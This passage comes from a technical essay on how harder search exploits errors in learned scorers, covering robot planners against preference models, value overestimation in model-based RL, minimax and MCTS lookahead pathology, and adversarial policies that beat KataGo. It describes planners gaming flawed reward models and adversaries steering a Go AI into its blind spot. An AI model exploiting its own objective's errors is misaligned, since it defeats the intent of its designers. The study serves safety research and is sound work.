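where $\lambda$ is called the temperature. Suppose three plans score 10, 9 and 5. At a temperature of 3 their weights are 52%, 38% and 10%, so the robot does something between the first two. At a temperature of 0.01 the first plan gets practically all the weight. As *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) puts the general rule, a lower temperature gives the best-performing plan more influence. In the limit MPPI simply takes the highest scorer, which is best-of-n applied to plans. At a very high temperature it averages all the plans equally and the scores stop mattering.

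Lowering the temperature therefore increases the optimization pressure on the scorer without adding any candidate plans.

### Harder search against preferences

In the preprint *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) varied this temperature and measured the true return, the task's actual total reward over an episode. Their scorer was a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of short clips. They fitted it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is $1/(1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)})$. The planner sampled 256 plans of 20 steps each, centred on the plan of a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. In the main experiments, the planner simulated its plans with the true physics, so failures could not come from mispredicting the robot's motion.

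The tasks and labels were as follows.

- HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated walking robots. Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs of clips for each, and agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs.
- In drawer-open, plate-slide and window-open, a robot arm manipulates an object. A program produced synthetic labels for up to 2,000 pairs, with deliberate noise, and agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of them.
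- Bakshi and Bose also labelled some drawer and plate-slide pairs themselves, watching two clips side by side in random order. They could answer "can't tell", and did so for 13–18% of pairs. On the rest they agreed with the true ranking about 97% of the time.

"Gentle" search means a temperature of 3, and "hard" search means a temperature of 0.01. Results for the learned scorer are averages over 20 runs (five trained scorers, several runs each). Brackets show the number of runs in which the arm succeeded.

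| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planning | Learned scorer, gentle | Learned scorer, hard | Perfect scorer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 (18) | 504 (11) | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 (20) | 216 (0) | 1,090 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 (20) | 436 (15) | 1,139 |

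The HalfCheetah results match the prediction. Harder search cut the true return from 480 to 262 with the learned scorer but raised it from 884 to 980 with the perfect scorer, so the shortfall grew from 404 to 718. The result was worse on the drawer task with human labels, where gentle search opened the drawer every time but harder search left it shut in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or below.

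Harder search can lower return even when the scorer has no errors. On Hopper, the perfect scorer's return fell from 575 to 396 as search got harder, and at temperatures of 1 and below the robot fell over before the end of the episode in most runs. The perfect scorer ranks plans by true reward over the next 20 steps, so a plan can rank highly while leaving the robot about to topple. The learned scorer's return fell from 468 to 356, but its shortfall against the perfect scorer shrank from 107 to 40. Someone who had measured only the learned scorer would probably have blamed the labels, even though most of the fall would have happened with a perfect scorer too.

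Searching against the learned scorer helped on window-open, where the return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of the number of labels. Adding labels had mixed effects on other tasks. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search stopped hurting on the drawer task and raised the return from 899 to 948, but it still cut the return on plate-slide from 977 to 319. Human labels were not always worse than synthetic ones. On plate-slide, hard search scored 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the same 300 pairs.

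Bakshi and Bose checked whether the result depended on their setup. When the planner used a learned physics model instead of the real physics, hard search still raised the return with the perfect scorer, to 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. With the learned scorer, harder search still lowered the return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. A scorer that used camera images did worse than the one that read the robot's state directly, and opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs under hard search.

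They also tried plain best-of-n on single actions, where the candidates were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, taking the action it rated highest out of 16 already did much worse than taking one noisy action at random, at 530 against 755 on the drawer and 375 against 878 on plate-slide. With 2,000 pairs, taking the highest-rated action beat the random action at every number of candidates they tried.

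### Why a held-out accuracy of 0.97 gave no warning

The usual check on a learned scorer is to hold back some labelled pairs from training and see how often it orders them correctly. The scorers trained on human drawer labels had an accuracy of 0.97 on such pairs, the best of any that Bakshi and Bose trained, and they led to the worst planning. (The figure rests on few comparisons, since a tenth of 300 pairs is only 30.)

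Part of the explanation lies in the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. The two researchers retrained the scorer on different versions of the same 300 pairs:

- With every pair labelled in its true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.
- With 55 random pairs removed, it again opened it in 6 of 10.
- With the 55 undecided pairs removed and all the others in their true order, it never opened it.

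People find it hard to compare two clips of similar quality. A planner compares 256 slight variations of one plan, so nearly all of its comparisons are between plans of similar quality. High accuracy on clearly different pairs helps little with these comparisons. Even with perfect labels on all 300 pairs, the drawer stayed shut in 4 of 10 runs, so the small number of labels was also a problem.

The more general explanation is that the test pairs and the planner's candidates come from different sources. Bakshi and Bose measured how well the scores correlated with true return among the planner's 256 proposals at many states. A drawer scorer with a held-out accuracy of 0.88 had a correlation of 0.07. The Hopper scorer's per-step rewards had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true rewards on the labelled data, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with true return among the planner's proposals.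 Across tasks, the correlation among proposals was unrelated to the usual checks.

This correlation did predict how search would begin. As the temperature falls from a very high value, the true return of the selected plans starts to rise or fall at a rate proportional to the correlation. The predicted rate was within 6% of the measured rate in eleven of thirteen settings. As the temperature falls further, the average true return of plans drawn according to the weights keeps rising as long as scores and true returns are positively correlated *under the current weights*. It starts to fall when the scorer stops correctly ranking the plans it already favours.

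This also helps to explain the result on window-open. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan makes it worse on average, so planning helps only if selection gains more than the noise loses. On most tasks the loss was 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations of true plan return, and the learned scorers recovered only part of it. On window-open the loss was 0.33 and selection gained between 0.7 and 1.0. The robot there spent most of its time in states unlike the labelled data, even without search, so unfamiliar states alone do not make a scorer exploitable.

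### Two patterns of exploitation

A robot can do badly while its scorer rates the episode highly, or do badly by both standards. Bakshi and Bose found both.

On the drawer task with synthetic labels, as the planner searched harder, the scorer's estimate for the episode the robot carried out rose sharply while the true return fell. In one recorded run, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that was absent from the training data and stayed there, because the scorer rated that corner highly. The researchers interpreted this as the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

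On the plate-slide task, and on the drawer task with human labels, the scorer's estimate of the episode fell along with the true return. Each plan scored well when it was chosen, but the planner carried out only its first action before planning again and switching to another plan that also looked good. With the human-label scorer, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle. This has been interpreted as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. Neither interpretation has been proven to be the mechanism.

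The difference matters for the prediction about mesa-objectives. In the first pattern, the planner got more of what its scorer rewards, and this hurt its performance on the task. In the second, harder search lowered even the scorer's reward, so a slightly wrong objective can't fully explain the failure. The planner was also failing to optimize its own objective over a whole episode. A more capable optimizer that planned further ahead or more consistently might avoid this failure, but it might then show the first pattern instead.

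The measurements also show where the return was lost. Over a drawer episode under hard search, choosing among the proposals changed the true 20-step returns by a total of −151 with 500 synthetic labels and −373 with human labels, compared with +632 for the perfect scorer. On plate-slide these totals stayed positive, so the planner was choosing plans that were better over 20 steps. The loss there came from what followed when the planner looked beyond those steps or changed plans.

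### Error spread times distance moved

Bakshi and Bose prove a bound on how much the scorer can mislead the planner at a single state. Suppose there are $N$ plans with scores $V_i$ and true values $U_i$, and let $e_i = V_i - U_i$ be the error on each. Without search, every plan has weight $1/N$. The search multiplies plan $i$'s weight by a factor $w_i$, and these factors average 1. Two quantities then matter. The error spread $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, and the distance moved is

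$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

The gain that the scorer reports from searching is the average of $(w_i-1)V_i$, and the true gain is the average of $(w_i-1)U_i$. Their difference is the average of $(w_i-1)e_i$. Subtracting the mean error $\bar e$ from every $e_i$ changes nothing, because the terms $w_i-1$ add up to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors, then gives

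$$\left|\,\text{reported gain} - \text{true gain}\,\right| = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)\right| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

An error that all the plans share has no effect, as in the oil-field example. The bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the errors, because they might be largest on the plans the search favours most.

The true gain is therefore at least the reported gain minus $\sigma_e s$. As an illustration with numbers that are not from the preprint, suppose there are 256 plans whose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the error spread is 0.5. The planner averages over its top-scoring plans and ignores the others.

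| Plans kept | Reported gain | Distance moved | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best 64 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Best 16 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 8.0 | −5.2 |

The guarantee is strongest at moderate optimization pressure. When the planner picks the highest-scoring of $N$ sampled plans, the guarantee weakens as $N$ grows, because the top score rises only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$ while the largest possible error rises as $\sqrt{N-1}$.

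The theorem built on this bound identifies the weights with the best guarantee. These weights are zero below some cutoff score and increase linearly above it, unlike MPPI's exponential weights, and the temperature must satisfy $\lambda s = \sigma_e$. If the error spread is as large as the score spread, no weighting guarantees any gain and the best choice is not to search. With suitable scaling, this means the planner can guarantee some gain exactly when scores and true returns are positively correlated among its proposals.

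These are worst-case results, and ordinary errors do less harm. If the errors were independent normal noise, picking the top-scoring plan would still be the best choice on average. This partly held in measurements at 2,042 states, where hard search gained more on average than the cautious rule in ten of thirteen settings, even though the cautious rule used the true error spread. But at its worst state in each setting, hard search lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of plan return, while the cautious rule did not lose at any state. A robot passes through many states in an episode, and a single bad choice may leave it unable to recover.

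### Calibrated temperature and labels from the planner's own trajectories

The spread of a scorer's errors is unknown when a robot is in use. Estimating it from the disagreement among several trained scorers gave values up to 2.8 times too low, because scorers trained on the same labels share their mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead draw 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, have someone rank each pair, and measure the share $c$ that the scorer orders the same way. For normally distributed values, $\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$ converts this share into a correlation. If the scorer gets 60 of the 100 pairs right, the estimated correlation is 0.31 and the planner searches gently, but if it gets 50 or fewer right, the planner does not search.

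The table compares this rule with hard search and with a "cautious ensemble", which scores a plan as the average of five scorers' outputs minus their standard deviation. The calibration pairs were ranked by their true returns.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
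| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With the calibrated temperature, the arm succeeded in every run. Yet on four of the five tasks, the robot would have done better by following the cloned policy without planning. On the drawer task with human labels, the best result under the rule came from not searching. The rule is a way to keep the robot from being misled, but it gives up most of the possible gain from search.

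The result also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the person whose labels trained the drawer scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, the robot barely searched and opened the drawer every time. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for this brought the first person's result back to 10 of 10. The method cannot detect a mistake that the scorer learned from the same person who ranks the pairs.

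Labelling clips of the planner's own behavior helped more. On the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the usual recorded clips, trained a scorer, ran the planner against it, and used the other half on clips of what the planner did. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. With the cautious ensemble it scored 975 and succeeded in all 10 runs, about as well as with 2,000 ordinary labels and better than the cloned policy. Harder search was now worth using because the scorer had been corrected on the kind of plan that the search tends to find. Training might similarly correct a mesa-objective on the plans its own search produces.

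These results come from simulations with small networks, and most of the comparisons between fixes use only 10 runs each. The two researchers provided the human labels themselves, and they disclose that a language model helped with the experiment code and the derivations. The bound is easy to check by hand, but the effect sizes need replication, especially for the human labels.

### When the search also supplies the training data

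Bakshi and Bose mostly kept the scorer fixed and varied the search. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards of its own actions, the two are harder to separate because the search determines the robot's actions, and the scorer is trained on data from those actions.

The scorer in this case is usually a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy afterwards. It allows a planner to look only a few steps ahead. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied a form of MPPI that looks three steps ahead and gives a plan the score

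$$\sum_{t=0}^{2}\gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^3 Q(s_3, \pi(s_3))$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards, and $\pi$ is a learned policy network.

They begin with a case in which search fails even though every estimate is perfect. In a chain of states, one action out of ten moves forward and the other nine lead to a dead end with no reward. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of 3 actions has a 63% chance of finding the one that moves forward at every step. With sequences of 10 actions, the chance is one in ten million. A deeper search can therefore do worse because good plans become too rare to find. This is another reason, besides Hopper's fall, to run the perfect scorer at each budget before attributing a failure to the learned one.

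Chang and colleagues mainly compare two learning algorithms with similar designs, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. Both learn similar models of their environment, but TD-MPC2 normally chooses actions by search, while MR.Q takes them directly from its policy network. The researchers removed the search from TD-MPC2 and added the same search to MR.Q, then tested both on 17 tasks. Adding search made MR.Q worse on 16 of them. Search helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of the 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, but on only 1 of the 5 tasks from another set, Gym.

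Accuracy did not explain the difference. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the typical error in plan values was 4 for MR.Q and 41 for TD-MPC2, yet search lowered MR.Q's return by 757, from 868 to 111, and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. These errors were measured along the trajectories of trained agents, not on the hundreds of candidates that a search compares at each step, so the result resembles that of the drawer scorer, which had high held-out accuracy.

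### How acting by search inflates the values

Value functions' tendency to overestimate is an old problem in reinforcement learning. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, updates its estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the *highest* estimated value among the actions available next. If those estimates contain errors, the highest is likely to be too high, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. The update then passes the excess to the estimate for the earlier action.

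*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) credits Thrun and Schwartz (1993) with analyzing this effect. In 2010 van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, in which one value function picks the next action and a second evaluates it, so that an error in the first does not inflate the estimate. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver applied the idea to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) and proved that the maximum of the estimates can exceed the true value even when the estimates are right on average. The TD3 algorithm (2018) took the lower of two value estimates, and *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) extended this to the lowest of several.

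Search brings the problem back in another form. Both algorithms update their value function towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The update asks what the policy network $\pi$ would do in $s'$ and how good that would be. If the robot acts by search, however, the data contain the actions that the search chose and not those that $\pi$ would have chosen. The value function has to judge actions that the robot has seldom tried.

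Training adjusts $\pi$ towards actions with high estimated value, so $\pi$ tends to settle on actions that the value function overrates. A robot that followed $\pi$ would try such an action, receive less reward than expected and correct the estimate, but a robot that follows the search may never try it. The inflated value then spreads to earlier states with each update. Running the search inside every update could remedy this by making the values describe the robot's actual behaviour, but Chang and colleagues rule it out as too computationally demanding, since each update would need 256 searches at the usual settings.

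Comparing the learned values with the returns the agents obtained showed that adding search to MR.Q produced overestimates in nearly every environment. Search helped MR.Q on only one task, controlling a four-legged robot called Ant, and that task also had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimation stayed high on the tasks where search harmed its performance. This is a correlation, and poor performance could itself produce overestimates, since an agent that keeps falling over will obtain a lower return than its value function predicts. Better evidence comes from reducing the overestimation and checking whether search starts to help.

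### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, both for updates and for scoring plans during search. The ten estimates are similar for actions that the data cover well, so using the lowest changes the scores of those actions little. Estimates for unfamiliar actions vary more, so their scores drop further. They tested the resulting algorithm, MRS.Q, on more than 50 tasks with the same settings. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, with or without controllable hands. Scores are averages, and each column has its own scale.

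| Algorithm | Acts by search | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

After the change, search improved performance or at least no longer harmed it. The gain was clearest on the humanoid with hands, whose tasks have the most joints to control. On Gym, the advantage over MR.Q without search was so small that the confidence intervals overlapped, and on DeepMind Control, MR.Q without search still did slightly better.

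MRS.Q differs from MR.Q in a few other ways, so the tests that changed one feature at a time matter more than the overall scores. Going back from ten value functions to two lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, while twenty did about as well as ten. Scoring plans by the average of the ten estimates, while still using the lowest for updates, lowered the score by 0.19 on the humanoid with hands. Pessimism therefore helps when choosing a plan as well as during learning. Giving TD-MPC2 the lowest of ten estimates raised its average score on all four sets of tasks, though the gain on Gym was within the noise.

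The same kind of caution had rescued only one of the five cases in Bakshi and Bose's experiments, probably because their scorers all learned from the same fixed set of labels. Where those labels were misleading, the scorers all made the same error, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Chang and colleagues' agents collected true rewards throughout training, so if the search acted on an error that all ten value functions shared, those rewards would eventually provide evidence against it.

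This second study is weaker evidence for the prediction about small errors than it first appears, because the systems with and without search were trained separately and their value functions learned from different data. The comparison shows that search can make a scorer's errors larger, which is different from exploiting existing errors more. A learned optimizer could face both effects, because its search would help determine the experience it learns from.

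### A tree search that gained from more time

Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026), in *V-VLAPS*, found a case in which a larger search budget made a learned scorer more useful. They started from Octo, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. An earlier system, VLAPS, uses such a model to suggest actions for a Monte Carlo tree search in a simulator, but does not estimate how promising a state is. V-VLAPS adds a small network that makes this estimate, using Octo's internal features to predict whether the task will succeed and giving less weight to successes further in the future.

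They compared the two versions on five sets of tabletop tasks, with 100 episodes for each set and each time limit.

| | 10 minutes per episode | 30 minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search without learned values | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Tree search with learned values | 87.4% | 91.6% |

With ten minutes of search, the learned values made no difference on average. On the three hardest tasks of one set, 13 of the 15 failures with learned values came from searches that ran out of time before the arm had moved. Every branch was then still far from success, and the predicted values all lay between −0.01 and 0.02, so they could not guide the search. With thirty minutes, the search reached states where the predictions differed. The largest gains over the version without learned values were 6 and 4 percentage points, on the two sets with the most room for improvement.

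The evidence is modest. The overall difference of 3.2 points is less than two standard errors, treating the episodes as independent. Ren and colleagues also did not test a randomly initialized or scrambled value network, which would have shown whether accurate predictions were responsible for the difference. Still, the results show no sign of the harm seen on the drawer or with MR.Q, although the conditions for it seem to be present. The value network learned from episodes in which Octo acted without search, so the search took it into states it had not been trained on.

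A difference in design may explain why. The tree search stops when one of its simulated plans completes the task, and it plans in the same simulator used for the test. An overrated branch can therefore waste time, but it won't be counted as a success. Bakshi and Bose's planner had no such check and acted on whichever plans had the highest learned scores.

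## Game programs, where deeper search usually repairs a faulty evaluation

The robot-arm search that gained from extra time used its simulator to check whether a plan completed the task. Programs that play board games have a similar check, because the rules determine who won a finished game. Most games of chess or Go are too long to search to the end, so the programs still need a scorer for unfinished positions, but they can use the true result wherever the search reaches the end of a game.

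### How looking ahead corrects an estimate

The classic search procedure for two-player games is minimax:

1. Starting from the current position, list every sequence of moves and replies up to a fixed depth.
2. Give each position at the end of a sequence its true result if the game is over there, and otherwise an estimate from the scorer, which game programmers call an evaluation function.
3. Work backwards. If it is the program's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the program can move to. If it is the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the worst.
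4. Play the move with the highest value.

A minimax search that covers the whole game gives perfect play. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper from the 1980s, Abramson (2013) points out that this guarantee disappears when the search stops early. The program then takes maxima and minima of estimates, which is generally not the same as estimating the true minimax value.

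In practice, searching deeper has usually helped. A chess program that evaluates positions just by counting pieces will give a high score to a position where it is a queen ahead, even if the opponent can checkmate on the next move. Searching one move deeper finds the checkmate and replaces the estimate with the true result. *Research Re: search & Re-search* (2024), a thesis on game-tree search, cites several studies that found a strong positive correlation between deeper search and better play. Faster hardware, which made deeper searches possible, was a key reason for the success of the chess computer Deep Blue.

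### How minimax can compound errors

Around 1980, Dana Nau, Donald Beal and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which looking further ahead made a program play worse. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) described an infinite class of game trees for which deeper search makes the decision increasingly random. Researchers call this decline lookahead pathology.

A tree with four end positions is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the opponent has two possible replies. Both of the program's next moves lose after the first reply, and both win after the second. The opponent will choose the first, so the position is lost for the program. Now suppose the scorer labels each end position "win" or "loss", with an independent 10% chance of error on each.

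- The first reply looks harmless if the scorer mistakes either of the two losing positions for a win, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$.
- The second reply looks harmless unless the scorer gets both winning positions wrong, so the probability is 99%.
- The program takes the position for a win if both replies look harmless, with a probability of $0.19 \times 0.99$, or about 19%.

Looking two moves ahead has nearly doubled the error rate. Taking the maximum causes this, because one overrated position is enough to make a lost position look won, as in the optimizer's curse. Taking the minimum has the opposite effect, because one underrated position can make a won position look lost.

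Some arrangements of wins and losses reduce the error instead, so the overall effect depends on the average over the whole tree. In one example game, each player always has two moves and wins are scattered at random, with 38% of end positions winning for the player who moves last. At this share, neither side has an advantage. The program has to choose between one winning and one losing move, and guesses if they look equal. The results below are for a scorer that is wrong 10% of the time at every depth.

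| Moves searched beyond each option | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 6 | 75% |

If the search reached the end of the game, the chance would jump to 100%.

Real scorers tend to become more accurate as the end of the game approaches, but that may not be enough to stop deeper search from making play worse. Pearl invented a game played on a square board filled at random with 1s and 0s. One player splits the board vertically and keeps one part, the other splits that part horizontally and keeps one part, and so on until one square remains. The horizontal player wins if that square holds a 1, and the vertical player wins if it holds a 0. The natural scorer counts the 1s. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau showed that this count is fairly accurate and improves as the board shrinks, yet on large enough boards,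 searching deeper could still lower the chance of choosing a correct move. According to Abramson, Pearl calculated that a scorer would have to become over 50% more accurate with every level of depth to avoid this problem.

### Why chess programs mostly escape

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues combined earlier explanations into three factors. Pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions, is strongest when there are many possible moves, when nearby positions tend to have unrelated values, and when the scorer distinguishes only a few levels of quality.

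The small tree shows the first two factors. If each player had three moves instead of two, and one reply again led only to losses, the 19% would rise to 27%. But if all four end positions were losses, the program would mistake the position for a win 3.6% of the time, and if all four were wins, it would mistake it for a loss 2% of the time. Looking ahead therefore reduces the error when neighbouring positions have the same outcome. In chess they often do, since a player who is a rook ahead will usually still be winning after most sensible moves. The third factor matters because a scorer that outputs only "win" or "loss" gives a small mistake the same weight as a large one.

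Nau and colleagues also tested real games. They found situations where looking ahead was counterproductive in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. They concluded that this pathology is more common than people had thought, though it remains an exception in ordinary play.

Pearl proposed another explanation, which is that real games have many possible early endings. A chess game can end in checkmate at almost any depth, while Pearl's board game always ends at the same depth. The deeper a chess program searches, the more finished games it finds, whose exact values counteract the noise. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports a mathematical version of this result, in which the pathology disappears from a tree if each position's probability of being an ending is above some threshold.

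Abramson tested this explanation without changing the game. Some unfinished boards are already decided. For example, a complete row of 1s guarantees a win for the horizontal player, who can keep the row in play until the end. Abramson compared the plain count of 1s with a scorer that used the same count but also recognized several such patterns as certain wins or losses. One player looked only at the next moves while the other searched progressively deeper, and they played the same 100 random boards at each depth.

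Wherever deeper search hurt play with the plain count, it no longer did with the second scorer. The second scorer also did much better on smaller boards, where deeper search had not hurt play with the plain count. In a game of 12 levels, a search down to level 10 won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the second scorer. Abramson tried only three board sizes, and the second scorer favours one of the players. But both scorers were tested with the same game and search, so the improvement must come from the added exact values.

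### Monte Carlo tree search can fail with a perfect scorer

Modern Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax. It repeats a short loop, and each repetition counts as one visit. From the current position, the search follows a path of moves until it reaches a new position. It scores that position, using the true result if the game is over, and adds the score to a running average for every position along the path. In the standard version, called UCT, the search chooses the next position $s'$ from position $s$ by maximizing

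$$\bar{Q}(s') + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s')}}$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average so far, $n$ is the number of visits, and $c$ controls how much the search explores moves it has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the sign of the average is reversed. UCT is certain to find the best move if it runs forever, but this says little about any particular budget.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT can also get worse with more search. They generated artificial games in which every position is truly a win or a loss. A player in a winning position always has one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate. The games were 50 moves deep, so the search seldom reached an ending. For each setting, they ran UCT on 500 games with budgets of 10 to 100,000 visits, evaluating positions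 with scores that imitated those of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

- With a critical rate of 1, where every inferior move loses, more search led to worse decisions at every setting they tried.
- At 0.9, the effect was clearest when there were many possible moves and the search explored widely.
- At 0.5, it was almost absent.

They also proved that with a critical rate of 1 and enough exploration, UCT gets worse with more search even if the scorer is perfect. Suppose every turn offers two moves, and the player to move first has one that wins and one that loses. Two moves into the game, every position reached through the winning move is a win for that player, compared with half of those reached through the losing move. After four moves the shares are 75% and 63%, and after eight they are 67.2% and 66.4%. A search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the results can no longer distinguish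 the two moves, even though every value in the average is correct. Minimax with the same values chooses correctly because it assumes that both players pick their best moves.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to approximate the true values of chess positions, and estimated that about 40–50% of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. But they did not show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and it showed few signs of doing so in Pearl's older games.

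### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The most thorough test of search against a known error used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the experiments. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network learns to estimate a game's final result by training on games that KataGo plays against itself.

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a group of stones is captured when the other side has filled every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops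 sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs.

Without search, the original KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3%. With a million visits it lost 82%, and with 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72%. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the loss rate clearly fell overall. A version patched against a simpler attack lost 100% of games without search and 95.7% with 4,096 visits.

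From December 2022, KataGo's developers added positions from the cyclic attack to its training. The retrained network became nearly immune to the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further until it won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated this against later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also produced their own version, v9, by alternately training KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. Each row of the table shows the share of games that the adversary won for one pair of opponents.

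| KataGo version | Adversary | Smaller search budget | Larger search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Original cyclic adversary | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | continuous-adversary | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | big-adversary | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| v9 | a9 | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
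| v9 | atari-adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| v9 | stall-adversary | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

The adversaries differ from row to row, so the table does not show which version of KataGo is the most robust. Within each pair, a larger search budget lowered the loss rate, in two cases almost to zero. But even with 65,536 visits, far more than it needs to beat human players, v9 lost 42% of its games against a9. *Iterated adversarial training*, a companion web page, cites this as evidence that a substantial weakness remains even with a lot of search.

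Tseng and colleagues also measured how much search KataGo needed to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. It needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries, so extra search repairs this error more slowly than it improves KataGo's play in general.

The distance to the capture probably explains part of this. The network's estimates are badly wrong while the ring is still on the board and become accurate once its loss is unavoidable. Search can correct the mistake only if it follows the right line of play as far as the capture while the ring can still be saved. *Positional adversarial training*, another companion page, notes that big-adversary leaves the surrounding groups with many empty points next to them, which may put the capture further ahead than KataGo searches.

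An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, then passed as well, ending the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. With just 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games, but 88% if the adversary accurately simulated KataGo's search. The true result was only two passes away, so even a tiny search had a chance of finding it.

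### The opponent leads the game into the error

KataGo lost these games to a program with thousands of GPU-days of training, which looked for the error in KataGo's scorer and steered each game towards it. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The loss rates therefore do not measure how often KataGo's own search finds the flaws in its scorer, whereas in the robot experiments the planner itself found the corner of the workspace that its scorer overrated. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

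Results against other programs also depend heavily on whether the opponent targets them. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But human players have beaten both programs with the cyclic attack, which confirms that they share KataGo's weakness.

KataGo's search is still partly responsible for its losses. It favors moves that lead to positions its network rates highly, and the network rates positions with a doomed ring very highly. The experiments cannot separate the effect of this preference from that of the adversary's steering, but they do show that a larger search budget helps once a game is heading for the error.

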